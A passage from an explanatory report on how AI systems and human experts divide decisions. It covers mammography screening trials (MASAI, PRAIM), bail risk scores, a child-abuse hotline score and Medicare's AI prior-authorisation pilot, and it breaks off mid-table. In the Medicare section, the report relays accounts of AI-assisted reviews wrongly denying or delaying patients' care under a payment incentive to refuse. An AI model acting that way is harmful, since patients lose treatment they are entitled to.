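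Mou and colleagues give the deferral rule a running record of whether the expert's recent decisions were right, so that it can send fewer cases to an expert whose accuracy is falling. This rule did better than standard deferral at classifying photographs, reading chest X-rays and detecting hate speech. The experts were simulated, though some of their patterns of decline came from real annotators. The method depends on feedback, which it gets only for cases it has sent to the expert. In screening, a missed cancer may take two years to appear, which is too late to detect that a radiologist is tiring during a session. Mou and colleagues also tested the method with late and missing feedback, and tested a simpler rule that uses only the case's position in the session. The simpler rule needs no feedback on the day, but it relies on the expert tiring in the same way as before.

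Experts may also be unavailable. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests deferral rules that keep learning as the experts' accuracy and availability change. A hospital with one radiologist on duty at night faces the same problem, because leaving a hard scan until morning can harm the patient even if the radiologist then reads it correctly.

### The MASAI trial

The largest randomised test of dividing the work this way is MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial. It used a milder form of deferral, in which the system set how many radiologists would read each mammogram but never made the decision itself.

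Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites, between April 2021 and December 2022, to either this standard double reading or reading with AI support. In the AI group, a system called Transpara scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they read the images first and then turned on marks that showed suspicious areas. They were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

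The analysis excluded nineteen women. The table combines the detection and workload results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

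| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers (95% interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Only 7.2% of the examinations in this group had a score of 10 and needed a second reader.

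The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. Lång and colleagues set the non-inferiority margin at a 20% increase after weighing interval cancers against the reading workload. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit was just below the margin of 1.20, so AI support narrowly met the non-inferiority criterion.

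The trial counted 12% fewer interval cancers, but this doesn't establish a reduction. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, and a difference of this size could easily be chance (P = 0.41). The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer cases per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, and Lund University both reported the 12% reduction. A European expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly calls it nonsignificant.

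The increase in sensitivity was significant (P = 0.031). Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers, which was 338 of 420 in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the control group. But radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers, and there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen by far more. Apart from chance, most of the extra cancers must be ones that would have appeared later, which may be deadly if not found early, or ones that would never have harmed the woman, which are treated needlessly once found.

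Hernström and colleagues give some reason to think that many belonged to the first kind. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and the increase was mainly in small tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not yet grown into surrounding tissue, and none of the increase was in the lowest grade. According to Allegretto, the team plans to study the next screening round. Fewer advanced cancers in the AI group would be much stronger evidence of a benefit.

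The trial establishes augmentation, since the screening programme found more cancers with AI support than without it. It can't establish complementarity because it had no group in which the system alone decided. The researchers didn't run the system on the control group's mammograms during the trial, but Lång told Allegretto that they are now doing so to find out how radiologists perform without help on examinations that the system rates as low or high risk. The trial also combined deferral with advice, so it can't separate the effect of moving the second readers to high-risk examinations from the effect of the scores and marks.

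Radiologists recalled only 39% of the women in the extra-high-risk group, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists should have the final decision. If the system had recalled everyone with a score of 10, it would have raised at least 3,400 false alarms instead of 772. This comparison isn't a fair test of the system alone, though, because a programme without radiologists would choose a higher cut-off.

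The benefit may have grown during the trial. After the first 80,000 women, 20% more cancers had been found in the AI group than in the control group, and by the end the difference was 29%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists had learned to work with the system and perhaps trusted it more. Subtracting the earlier counts from the final ones gives 94 cancers in the AI group and 59 in the control group among the last 26,000 or so women. But the control group's detection rate fell in that period, from 5.1 to about 4.6 per 1,000. Practice with AI can't explain that fall, so chance probably contributed to the wider gap.

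All 16 radiologists worked at one unit, most had long experience, and the trial used one make of mammography machine. The Swedish programme also recalls few women by international standards. A programme that recalls many more, or that already uses only one reader per mammogram, could get a different result.

### Germany's PRAIM study

PRAIM was larger and closer to ordinary practice, but it was not randomised. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, where two radiologists read every mammogram. Each of the 119 radiologists chose for each scan whether to use AI software. The software tagged 57% of all scans as normal. Its "safety net" covered the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these scans unsuspicious, an alert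 showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They also recalled slightly fewer women, though that difference could be due to chance. These figures are statistically corrected, because radiologists often used the AI software for scans tagged as normal and their usual software for the rest, which gave the AI group more than its share of easy scans. Before the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without it, a difference of about 8%. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the pair of readers and the system's tag, and got similar results with several other methods. AI seems to have increased detection, but the size of the increase is less certain than it would be after a randomised trial.

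More than half of the increase was in situ cancer, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, and the confidence interval for that difference included zero. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that some of the in situ cancers might never have become dangerous. They did not yet have data on interval cancers.

The safety net shows how advice can work when the clinician gets it only after judging the case herself. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, though the other radiologist might have found some of them. Radiologists were probably right to reject some of the other 1,156 alerts, sparing women a needless recall, but some of those alerts may have pointed to cancers that were then missed, which the follow-up should reveal.

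### Leaving normal scans to the system

In both MASAI and PRAIM, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and 15% fewer women would have been recalled.

Little would have been lost because radiologists found few cancers among the scans tagged as normal. The AI group had 154,891 of these scans, from which radiologists recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers. That is one cancer for every 95 recalls, compared with one for every seven in the AI group as a whole. Each scan had two readers, so radiologists did about 15,500 readings for each cancer they found. They could probably find more cancers by spending that time elsewhere, for example on the alerts they rejected.

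But this was a calculation, not a trial. It omits cancers that both the system and the radiologists missed, which will be found only as interval cancers or in the next screening round. It also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans as they did before.

The result depends heavily on how many scans the system decides alone. In PRAIM's AI group, the 59% of scans tagged as normal contained about 1% of the cancers that the programme found. In earlier studies of the system used in MASAI, cited by Lång and colleagues, the tenth of scans with the highest scores contained 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening. If radiologists read only that tenth, they would miss 10% to 13% of the cancers they now detect, which helps explain why MASAI kept one reader for scans with lower scores. Eisemann and colleagues want guidelines to define when AI-supported reading can replace double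 reading. A later section shows how accurate a system must be to decide without a person.

### The case for separate roles

Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and the cardiologist Eric Topol want hospitals to go further in dividing the work. They argue in an editorial in *Radiology* that AI assistance has disappointed because of both over-reliance and under-reliance. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* quotes Rajpurkar as saying that "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves." He and Topol propose three arrangements:

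- The system starts, for example by summarising the patient's record, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- The radiologist interprets the scan, and the system then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- A rule allocates cases, so that the system handles some alone, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that he considers the last of these, deferral, the most promising. An allocation rule could let a system clear normal scans and pass only abnormal ones to a radiologist.

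The experiments on reliance support part of this argument. For example, a rule assigning each case to either the system or the radiologist would have prevented Agarwal's radiologists from counting the evidence in the same X-ray twice. But in MASAI and PRAIM, radiologists saw the system's output and found more cancers, which is evidence against the stronger claim that assistance generally fails. This may be partly because both programmes carefully controlled when the output appeared.

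Separating the tasks doesn't always remove the need to trust the system. If the system summarises the record and leaves out an earlier cancer, a radiologist who reads only the summary can't know it is missing. If the system drafts the report from her findings, she still has to check the draft, and the radiologist with 72 seconds per report showed how that can go wrong. When cases are divided between the system and the radiologist, somebody still has to decide which ones the system is good enough to handle. That decision is easier in one respect, because a hospital can base it on thousands of past cases instead of asking a radiologist to guess about each new one.

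Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes, and for an independent way to certify systems for clinical use. Rajpurkar co-founded a radiology AI company, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*.

### Clinicians left with the hard cases

Deferral leaves the clinician with fewer cases, but harder ones. In the 1,000-scan example, her error rate rises from 5.8% to 10% when she reads only the hard scans, although her skill has not changed. A manager who compares her overall error rates before and after deferral might conclude that she has become careless. A fair comparison would use her earlier error rate on hard scans.

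The radiologist also saves less time than the number of scans removed suggests. PRAIM's radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on scans tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. Removing the scans tagged as normal would have cut the AI group's scans by 59% but its reading time by only about 46%. If a hospital cut its radiologists' hours by 59%, they would have to rush the remaining scans.

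The work may also be more tiring without easy cases in between. The example assumes that the clinician's error rate on hard scans stays at 10%, but researchers would probably have measured that rate while she was reading a mix of easy and hard scans. If it rises to 17%, the split results in 58 errors, no fewer than if the clinician read every scan herself, and the hospital's only gain is her time.

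On the other hand, a radiologist may pay closer attention when cancer is less rare. In PRAIM's AI group, there were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 scans overall and 15.7 per 1,000 among those not tagged as normal. The MASAI researchers showed radiologists the risk scores for a similar reason, hoping this would lead to fewer false alarms when the risk was low and fewer missed cancers when it was high. Researchers would have to measure in the clinic whether this benefit outweighs the fatigue, because they can't calculate it from readings of mixed cases.

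Leaving easy scans to the system could weaken radiologists' skills over time. They learn to recognise disease partly by seeing many healthy people, and they need that experience to notice when the system starts sorting scans badly. A hospital could send a random 5% of the easy scans to a clinician without telling her which they are. In the example, she would read 35 more scans per 1,000, and there would be about one extra error, since she is wrong on 4% of easy scans and the system on 1%. If a new scanner raised the system's error rate on easy scans to 5%, the hospital could expect about 17 or 18 system errors among the 350 rechecked scans in every 10,000, instead of three or four. It would miss the errors the clinician also made, but the rise would probably still be visible. For trainees, 35 easy scans in 1,000 may be too few. Rajpurkar suggests that a trauma centre could let the system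 read chest X-rays first overnight and have the doctor go first when teaching residents.

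## Courts, child protection and insurance decisions

A judge who jails a harmless defendant doesn't learn of the mistake. A jailed defendant can't skip a court date, so the decision looks right whatever he would have done if released. Radiologists who miss a tumour in screening, by contrast, often learn of their mistake when the patient returns with symptoms.

### Selective labels

Researchers call it the selective-labels problem when a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and jails 300, and 140 of those released fail to return to court. Anyone with the court's records can count these 140 wrong releases. The number of wrong detentions could be anything from 0 to 300, because nobody can observe whether the jailed defendants would have returned.

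Suppose a risk score would have jailed 100 of the 700 and released 60 of the 300. Researchers can check the 100, since they know who came back. If 45 of them missed court, the score would have prevented 45 missed dates and jailed 55 people needlessly. Researchers can't check the other 60, because they were in jail and had no chance to miss court. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem in small loans. A lender could test a system on loans that its officers had granted and the system would have refused, but not on loans that only the system would have granted.

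The judge may have jailed the 60 defendants for reasons that aren't in the data, such as a threat made in the courtroom. If so, they are more dangerous than their scores suggest, and assuming that they would have behaved like released defendants with the same scores makes the system look better than it is.

### Lenient and strict judges

Some researchers get around the problem by comparing judges who release people at different rates. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies that do this, including one by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018). The method requires a court that assigns cases more or less at random, so that every judge gets a similar mix of defendants.

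In a hypothetical example, two judges each hear 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 800 people, of whom 160 miss court, and the strict judge releases 600, of whom 90 miss court. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, the other 200 people account for the 70 additional missed court dates. The estimated rate of missing court is therefore 35% among these 200 people, whom the strict judge would have jailed.

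To test a system, researchers can take the lenient judge's 800 releases, whose outcomes they know, and have the system pick the 200 riskiest to jail. If 60 of the remaining 600 missed court, the system did better than the strict judge, who had the same release rate but 90 missed court dates.

However, the lenient judge had already jailed 200 people, perhaps for good reasons that aren't in the system's data. The 60 missed dates therefore result from her decisions and the system's combined. The comparison also can't be applied to defendants whom every judge jails, and it is invalid if the strict judge gets harder cases.

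### The Dane County trial

Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and their colleagues used a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, for an analysis published in *PNAS* in 2025. At a first hearing there, a judge either releases the arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demands cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond. The judge was shown the recommendation in a randomly chosen subset of cases.

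With randomisation, researchers can compare the judge's errors with and without the recommendation, even though nobody can count every error. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 cases.

| | Without recommendation | With recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then offended | 150 | 135 |
| Released, did not offend | 600 | 605 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 260 |

Because defendants were assigned to the groups at random, both groups contain about the same number of people who would not offend if released. With the recommendation, the judge releases five more of these people, so she must have demanded bail from five fewer. She also releases 15 fewer people who go on to offend. She therefore makes 20 fewer errors, although nobody knows how many of the 250 or the 260 would not have offended if released. This reasoning assumes that the recommendation affects defendants only through the judge's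 decision.

The real trial's interim data covered 1,891 first arrests.

| Judge's decision | PSA recommendation | Judge didn't see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Total | | 943 | 948 |

The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 70% of cases when she had not seen it and in 76% when she had. She demanded cash bail in 25% and 26% of cases, respectively. Her error rate did not change significantly for any of the three outcomes, so the trial did not find that the PSA improved her decisions.

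The system never decided a case alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate bounds on how well it would have done. They could not know how people would have behaved without bail in the 89 cases where the judge demanded it and the PSA would not have. The system alone would have avoided 89 of the judge's errors if all these people would have behaved well, and made 89 errors that she avoided if all would have offended. The difference between their error rates could therefore fall anywhere in a range 19 percentage points wide (178 of 943 cases). The group where the judge saw the recommendation had only 70 such cases, and using both groups narrows the range to about 15 points or less.

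Even a wide range can settle the comparison, because the judge released 195 people against the PSA's recommendation. Suppose 10% of them went on to commit a violent crime, twice the rate in the trial as a whole. The system's recommendation of bail would have been right for about 20 of them and wrong for about 175. Even if nobody in the 89 uncertain cases would have committed a violent crime, the system would still have made 66 more errors than the judge.

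The trial's results follow this pattern. The system alone would have demanded needless bail substantially more often than the judge, and its overall error rate for violent crime was significantly higher. Some of the judge's advantage may come from where the system's cut-off was set, rather than from a better ability to tell dangerous people from harmless ones. The PSA formula recommended bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge demanded it in about 25%, and a higher cut-off would have reduced the system's needless bail recommendations. The comparison of lenient and strict judges avoids this problem by holding the release rate equal.

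The result also depends on how bad each error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues define the total harm per case as

share wrongly released + *ℓ* × share given needless bail

where *ℓ* is the harm of needless bail relative to a wrong release. For violent crime, the judge was clearly better than the system whenever *ℓ* was at least 0.35. For missed court dates, it had to be at least 1.63. At lower values the data could not separate them, and no value between 0.01 and 100 clearly favoured the system. Someone who thinks a violent crime is as bad as ten needless bail decisions has an *ℓ* of 0.1, so the trial can't tell that person whether to prefer the judge. The paper's introduction claims that the system also had a significantly higher error rate for missed court dates, but that claim counts both errors equally (*ℓ* = 1), which is below the paper's own threshold of 1.63.

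Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model, whose decisions were again harsher and less accurate than the judge's. The model is now old and they used a single prompt, so the result is weak evidence about current models. They then looked for the best rule for when to show the judge the PSA's recommendation. That rule showed it only for defendants with high scores and a warning of violence, and it lowered the error rate for new crimes by just one percentage point.

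These data come from one county and about 40% of the trial's cases. In a wider review in *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Their use in court is therefore limited evidence of what would happen if judges followed them closely.

### Miscalculated scores at a child-abuse hotline

Child protection offers better evidence that people can catch a system's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, they have seen a score from 1 to 20, based on the risk that a child will be removed from home or that someone will report the family again. If the risk of removal scores 18 or more, the screen labels the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

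After the launch, the county discovered that a fault had fed the model wrong data, often zeros where a family had a history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores that workers should have seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, excluding those the county had to investigate by law.

Workers used the tool but didn't follow it blindly. Among cases that the model would have labelled mandatory with correct data, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards. They investigated 66% of all cases that the screen labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake.

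They were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the displayed score was too high, they made little correction except in the top bracket. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers then visited the families and opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

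De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers succeeded because they had other information. They heard the call, could open the county's records, which held the correct family history, and had learned the job before the tool existed. This makes them more like Meehl's clinician who has seen the broken leg than like the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment, who mostly had the same X-ray as the system and did not improve.

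The finding is limited, though, because De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the workers' decisions mainly with the score the model should have produced, which can itself be wrong about a child. Workers could find a missing family history by looking it up, but a misjudgement the model makes with correct data is harder to find because no record contradicts it. Selective labels also limit the check against the social workers' decisions, since nobody visited the families whose reports the hotline closed. Workers still investigated more than half of the families whom the screen had wrongly labelled mandatory.

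Later experiments with mock legal judgements were less encouraging. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people who saw an incorrect AI assessment before judging a case made judgements that differed more from the testimony than those of people who judged first. An incorrect assessment can therefore mislead people even when they have other evidence. Participants in an experiment may also check the evidence less carefully than a hotline worker who fears leaving a child in danger.

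Overrides can be unfair even when some of them are right. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2019 study of bail in Kentucky, which found that the gap in jailing between Black and white defendants widened after the state introduced a risk tool. Judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants, and judges in whiter counties followed the tool more closely. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the share of reports that workers investigated fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children.

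### Medicare's prior authorisation pilot

Private US insurers often require doctors to get approval before treating a patient, which is called prior authorisation. Traditional Medicare, the US public insurance for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, has rarely required it. In January 2026, Medicare began a six-year test of prior authorisation in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called WISeR, covers 13 services, including spinal injections for pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. It could affect nearly 6.5 million patients, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics* (2026).

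The rules come from a notice by the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (2025). A doctor sends the request and the patient's records to a technology company, which uses AI to help check them against Medicare's existing coverage rules. If the company refuses the request, it must give a detailed reason. The doctor can resubmit as often as she likes and ask to discuss the case with another clinician. She may also treat the patient without first sending a request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays. If Medicare denies a claim, the usual appeals are available.

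The pilot promises human review. Companies must have clinicians with relevant expertise to validate determinations, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the pilot, reports that Cohere Health, the company for Texas, says its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals". If so, this is a form of deferral in which the system can approve a request alone but a clinician decides every refusal. This division is sensible if the main worry is a patient losing treatment, because a wrong automatic approval mostly costs money.

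The clinician still needs time, evidence and a motive to disagree with the system. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports critics' concern that busy clinicians will defer to the AI. The companies in the pilot also earn a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a reason to refuse requests. CMS says it will adjust their pay for accuracy and speed, but how far this offsets the incentive to refuse depends on the size of the adjustments.

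Patients and doctors have reported delays, errors and refusals. KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old rancher in Oklahoma who used to drive two and a half hours to a clinic for each spinal injection. He said that this year he made the trip twice for one injection, spending ten hours on the road. Fu's *New Medicare program using AI leaves WA patients in pain* reports that Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle who can barely walk 100 yards, was refused one part of a spinal treatment, which he said blocked the whole procedure. A report from Senator Cantwell's office includes a complaint about a denial "with no explanation", although the rules require an explanation.

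The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the agency's records. Cohen (2026), writing for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says the records show widespread delays and denials, and reports of patient harm. According to TechTarget, they also show that within three months CMS had asked at least four of the six companies for information or a plan to correct problems. Those requests are stronger evidence of a troubled launch than individual complaints are, but neither shows what share of refusals were wrong. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre running the pilot, says it aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care.

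The first figures on the pilot's effects come from a research letter in *JAMA*, which TechTarget summarises. In the first six months, use of the targeted services fell by about 20% in the six states compared with others, and spinal injections fell by about 15%. Services that didn't need approval showed no significant change, so the pilot probably caused the fall. But the researchers could not tell whether the treatments patients missed were wasteful. This is the selective-labels problem again, because nobody can observe whether an injection would have worked for a patient who never had it. Comparing pain and hospital visits among similar patients in pilot and other states would help. CMS cites an earlier pilot of this kind that found no increase in emergency care, hospital stays or deaths, but it covered non-emergency ambulance rides, and refusing those is different from refusing treatment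 for pain.

Approval rates and appeal results are also poor measures of error. In Texas, officials estimated that 62% of requests succeeded at the first attempt, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, but missing documents could explain some of the other 38%. Undark (2026) reports that Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, overturned 81% of the denials that patients or doctors appealed in 2024. If people appeal 100 of 1,000 denials and win 81, the share of all denials that would be overturned on appeal could be anywhere from 8% to 98%, because nobody appealed the other 900.

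A random sample would give a better answer. Khosravi and Huo propose redoing a random selection of cases with the person alone or the system alone, and recording each case's chance of selection. If one case in five is selected, each selected case counts five times in the estimate. Medicare could have independent clinicians judge a sample of requests without seeing the system's output or the company's decision. They could determine how often the company misapplied the coverage rules, but not whether a refused patient would have benefited.

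### Disputes over accuracy and over aims

Some of these disagreements would remain even if the system made no mistakes. A perfect forecast of who will miss court would end the argument about the PSA's false alarms, but people could still disagree about whether a missed date justifies cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct whenever the person would have offended if released on a signature bond, even if bail would not have prevented the offence. They acknowledge that the right decision may depend on what would happen under both cash bail and a signature bond.

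At the Allegheny hotline, the risk score covers only part of what a worker has to decide. She may accept a family's score of 19 out of 20 and still close the report because a colleague investigated the family last week. Her decision should not be counted as a rejection of the system's prediction because, as De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, a worker can trust a score without following it.

Measuring accuracy can show whether decisions in the Medicare pilot follow the coverage rules, but whether doctors should have to ask first depends on the pilot's aims. Supporters argue that Medicare's practice of paying for each service encourages waste. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, cites estimates that traditional Medicare spent between $2.5 billion and $7.3 billion on low-value services in 2019. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, objects that the pilot puts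 up barriers and delays critical care for the patients who need it most. Even if an audit found every decision correct under the rules, Curry would still have spent ten hours travelling for an injection that Medicare covers.

The two kinds of error also hurt different people. D'Amour notes that a bad loan mainly hurts the lender, while a wrong refusal mainly hurts the applicant. A needlessly strict bail decision hurts the defendant, and a wrongful refusal by Medicare hurts the patient. The errors that hurt applicants, defendants and patients are also the hardest to observe, so an agency that adjusts its system using only the errors it can count will tend to make the system too strict.

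## How accurate is accurate enough

How accurate a system needs to be before people use it depends on what it will do, how well people do the same job now, and how much harm each kind of error causes. A system that is too inaccurate to decide alone may still give useful advice.

### Advising, second reading and deciding alone

A system that only advises can improve a clinician's decisions even if it is less accurate than she is, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose a clinician is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, a system is right in 800, and their errors are unrelated. The system is right in 80 of the 100 cases she gets wrong, and wrong in 180 of the 900 she gets right. If she accepts 60% of the right advice and 15% of the wrong advice in these cases, she corrects 48 errors and makes 27 new ones, and her accuracy rises from 90% to 92.1%.

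She has 180 chances to be misled and 80 to be corrected, so she benefits only if she accepts right advice at more than 2.25 times the rate at which she accepts wrong advice. If the system is right in only 600 cases, the required ratio rises to six. In the colorectal data from Campagner and colleagues, the endoscopists needed a ratio of about 1.4 and achieved 2.1, so the system helped them even though it was less accurate than they were.

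A system that replaces the second of two readers has to find what the first reader misses. Suppose one radiologist finds 80 of 100 cancers and a second radiologist finds ten of the other 20, for a total of 90. A system that finds 85 cancers by itself, but only six of the 20 the first radiologist missed, would bring the total to 86. One that finds only 75 by itself, but 12 of those 20, would bring it to 92. The hospital should therefore compare a radiologist working with the system to two radiologists, including their false alarms, much as the MASAI trial compared entire procedures for reading mammograms.

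To decide alone, a system has to do better than every practical alternative, including a clinician working without it and a clinician who reviews its outputs.

### The break-even for review

Simple arithmetic, rather than any published standard, shows when review is worthwhile. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of its correct outputs that she spoils. Then

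error rate after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*

Review lowers the error rate only if she corrects more errors than she introduces, so *ec* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*s*. This gives the break-even:

*e* > *s* / (*c* + *s*)

If she corrects 40% of errors and makes 2% of correct outputs wrong, the break-even error rate is 0.02/0.42, or 4.8%. The last column of the table assumes she is wrong in 10% of cases without the system.

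| System's error rate | Error rate after review | Fewest errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.6% | Clinician without the system |
| 10% | 7.8% | Review |
| 5% | 4.9% | Review, by a tenth of a point |
| 2% | 3.2% | System alone |
| 1% | 2.6% | System alone |

Review also has to beat the clinician's unassisted error rate, *u*. With these figures, it does so when the system's error rate is below

(*u* − *s*) / (1 − *c* − *s*) = 0.08 / 0.58 = 13.8%

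A hospital that wants the fewest errors should therefore leave the system out if its error rate is above 13.8%, review its outputs if the rate is between 4.8% and 13.8%, and let it decide alone if the rate is below 4.8%. When the rate is just above 4.8%, the time that review takes may matter more than the few errors it prevents. Reviewing 1,000 outputs prevents 22 errors at an error rate of 10%, but only one at 5%.

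The break-even depends only on the ratio of *s* to *c*, so halving the share of correct outputs that a reviewer spoils lowers it as much as doubling the share of errors she corrects. In the knee MRI study, the radiologists' final answers were right in 203 of the 306 cases where the system was wrong, so *c* was 66%. But they were wrong in 249 of the 1,242 cases where it was right, so *s* was 20%. The break-even was therefore about 23%. The system's error rate was below that, at 19.8%, so the radiologists made the results worse.

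The endoscopists in the colorectal study corrected 42% of the system's errors, a smaller share than the radiologists did, but they changed only 5.5% of its correct outputs to wrong ones. Their break-even error rate was about 12%, and the system was wrong in 27% of cases, so their involvement reduced errors substantially. A hospital that judged reviewers only by how many errors they caught would have preferred the radiologists.

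These calculations describe one system and one group of clinicians. To predict results with a better system, a hospital has to assume that *c* and *s* stay the same, and they may not. The errors that remain after an upgrade may be harder to spot, and reviewers who rarely find an error may look less carefully. Both would lower *c* and raise the break-even. But reviewers who trust the new system may overrule it less often, which would lower *s*. Suppose an upgrade cuts the system's error rate from 10% to 2%, *c* falls from 40% to 20%, and *s* falls from 2% to 0.2%. The break-even is then about 1%, and review still helps slightly, reducing the error rate from 2% to 1.8%. The hospital would have to measure *c* and *s* again after the upgrade.

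### Weighting missed cases and false alarms

The break-even above counts every error equally. If errors differ in harm, review is worthwhile when

*e* / (1 − *e*) > (*s* / *c*) × (harm of an error she introduces / harm of an error she corrects)

In the earlier screening example, the system calls 9,128 people negative, 20 of whom have cancer. Suppose a reviewer rereads all their scans and finds eight of the 20 missed cancers, but wrongly calls 2% of the healthy people positive, adding 182 false alarms. The number of errors in this group rises from 20 to 194. But if a missed cancer does more than 23 times as much harm as a false alarm, she has reduced the total harm, though she had to read 1,141 scans for each cancer she found.

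The opposite can happen with the 872 positive scans, of which 792 are false alarms. If she dismisses half of the false alarms and four of the 80 real cases, the total number of errors falls by 392. But if a missed cancer does more than 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the four missed cases do more harm than the 396 false alarms she removed would have done.

A hospital can estimate this ratio by asking how likely a disease has to be before its clinicians would order the follow-up test. If they would do a biopsy when the chance of cancer is at least 2%, they accept up to 49 needless biopsies for each cancer found, which means they treat a missed cancer as 49 times as bad as a needless biopsy. By that standard, the hospital should have a reviewer read both the positive and the negative scans, if it has the time. In the earlier comparison between a more sensitive system and a more specific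 reader, the system raised 119 extra false alarms for each extra case it found in screening and 4.8 in a specialist clinic. These clinicians would accept up to 49, so they should prefer the reader in screening and the system in the clinic.

### How many cases a claim needs

A hospital can't apply any of these thresholds until it knows the system's error rate. Under the rule given earlier, the upper 95% limit on that rate is about 3/*n* after *n* cases without an error, so 250 such cases rule out only error rates above 1.2%. Each error found raises the limit.

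| Errors found | Upper limit after 250 cases | Upper limit after 1,250 cases |
|---|---|---|
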